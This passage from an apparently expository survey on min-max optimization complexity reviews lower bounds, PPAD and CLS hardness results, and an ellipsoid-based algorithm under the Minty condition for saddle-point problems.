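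Problems with whole-number strategies remain hard in high dimensions even then. Chirkov and colleagues study conic functions, which have no plateaus above their minimum. If a conic function does not fall from y to z, it never drops below its value at z further along the same ray. They prove that minimising a conic function over the integer points with n coordinates between −r and r takes at least 3^(n−1)·log₂(2r − 1) comparisons in the worst case. For fixed n, they give an algorithm that uses a number of comparisons polynomial in log r. The maximum of finitely many conic functions is conic, so φ is conic whenever the payoffs are.

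### When the inner problem is not quasi-concave

If f is still quasi-convex in x but no longer quasi-concave in y, then φ is still quasi-convex and cutting planes still need few steps, but a single step may take exponentially long. For example, let the maximiser give each node i of a graph a number yᵢ between −1 and 1, and let the payoff be the sum of (yᵢ − yⱼ)²/4 over all edges. This payoff is convex in y, so it has a maximum at a corner of the cube, where every yᵢ is −1 or 1 and the payoff equals the number of edges whose ends have different signs. Maximising that number is the max-cut problem, which is NP-hard. Evaluating φ even once is therefore NP-hard, even though the payoff does not depend on x.

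Extra structure can help. *Nonlinear optimization for matroid intersection and extensions* (2008) maximises quasi-convex functions that depend on y only through a fixed number of linear combinations with integer coefficients. Under suitable conditions on the coefficients and the set of options, it computes the possible values of these combinations and checks only the corners of their convex hull, in polynomial time. EXOTIC's tree search is another option when x has few dimensions. For polynomial payoffs, *The Saddle Point Problem of Polynomials* (2018) solves a sequence of semidefinite programs that, for generic polynomials, either finds a saddle point or proves that none exists. The sequence is guaranteed to be finite, but it may be long.

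If f is concave in y but has no convexity property in x, the outer problem is the hard part. Best responses are easy to compute, but φ may have many local minima, so the usual aim is only a stationary point. Wu, Gu and Yang (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*, study smooth payoffs whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L. They call x ε-stationary if the minimiser of φ(z) + L‖z − x‖² over z in X is within ε/(2L) of x. Finding such a point takes at least on the order of 1/ε³ gradient evaluations, or 1/ε⁶ if the gradients are noisy. These bounds apply to methods that change a coordinate only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry there. Known algorithms match the bound for noisy gradients, and match the noiseless bound up to a logarithmic factor.

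### When neither player's problem has the right shape

In May 2026, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that even stationary points can be out of reach. Both players choose from [0, 1]^d, and the payoff and its gradient are 1-Lipschitz. The algorithm can query both at any pair, and has to find a pair (x, y) with

−∇_x f(x, y)·(x′ − x) ≤ ε and ∇_y f(x, y)·(y′ − y) ≤ ε

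for all x′ and y′ in the cube. If ε shrinks like a suitable power of 1/d, every algorithm needs at least 2^(d^c) queries in the worst case, for some constant c > 0. The bound holds however much computation the algorithm does between queries. The paper leaves open whether a polynomial number of queries is enough for each fixed ε.

The hard payoffs are not quasi-convex in x. They contain terms Mᵢ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖², where xᵢ and yᵢ are blocks of x and y and the coefficients Mᵢ take both signs. Some parts of the construction switch off all other terms that involve a block. If Mᵢ is negative there, the payoff rises and then falls as xᵢ moves along a line through yᵢ, which a quasi-convex function cannot do. If Mᵢ is positive, quasi-concavity in y fails in the same way.

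A month later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved that finding the same kind of stationary point, also with ε inversely polynomial in d, is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, among them finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members. The result holds even for quadratic payoffs that are linear in each variable, with each variable in at most three terms. Quasi-convexity in each coordinate separately is therefore not enough to avoid this hardness. The product x₁x₂, for example, is linear in each variable but not quasi-convex in the two together, because it is 0 at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 1/4 halfway between them.

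These results require many dimensions. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) treats the smallest case, in which each player chooses one number from [0, 1]. The task is to find a pair of numbers that moves by less than ε under one step of projected gradient descent-ascent with step size 1. For smooth payoffs, any deterministic algorithm that queries values and gradients needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case. If the algorithm instead receives a program that computes the payoff and its gradient, the problem is hard for CLS, the class of problems in PPAD that can also be solved by repeated local improvement. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in log(1/ε) would therefore solve every problem in CLS in polynomial time.

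Nested bisection is much faster for payoffs that are pseudo-convex in x and pseudo-concave in y. The sign of each partial derivative shows on which side of the current point that player's best reply lies, so two runs find an approximate saddle point using on the order of log²(1/ε) queries. If the payoff is also smooth, a descent-ascent step barely moves a sufficiently accurate saddle point, so that point also solves the problem Kalavasis and colleagues pose. Their lower bound therefore cannot hold for such payoffs.

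### A polynomial-time method under the Minty condition

There seems to be no published complexity theorem for quasi-convex–quasi-concave games as a class. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2025) gives the closest positive result, an algorithm that updates both players at once. With z = (x, y) and F(z) = (∇_x f, −∇_y f) as before, F(z) separates any z that violates the first-order conditions from the points that satisfy the Minty inequality. This suggests using F(z) as the cut in an ellipsoid method.

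The plain ellipsoid method can fail because the set of Minty points may have zero volume and a cut can pass arbitrarily close to it. Minimising φ avoids this problem because, under the Hölder condition, points near a minimiser are nearly optimal. Anagnostides and colleagues instead take a descent step from the centre of the ellipsoid and use F at the new point to define the cut, much as extragradient does. This cut misses every Minty point by a margin of order ε², so the ellipsoid cannot shrink indefinitely. If F is Lipschitz and a Minty point exists, the method finds a point that satisfies the first-order conditions up to ε in time polynomial in the dimension and log(1/ε).

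Deciding whether a Minty point exists is coNP-complete, but the method can run without settling that first. It returns either an approximate solution or a proof that there is no Minty point. The numerical ratio game has no Minty point, so the method may return only the proof. Bisection on t, with a linear program at each step, still solves that game in polynomial time, so the Minty condition is sufficient for tractability but not necessary.
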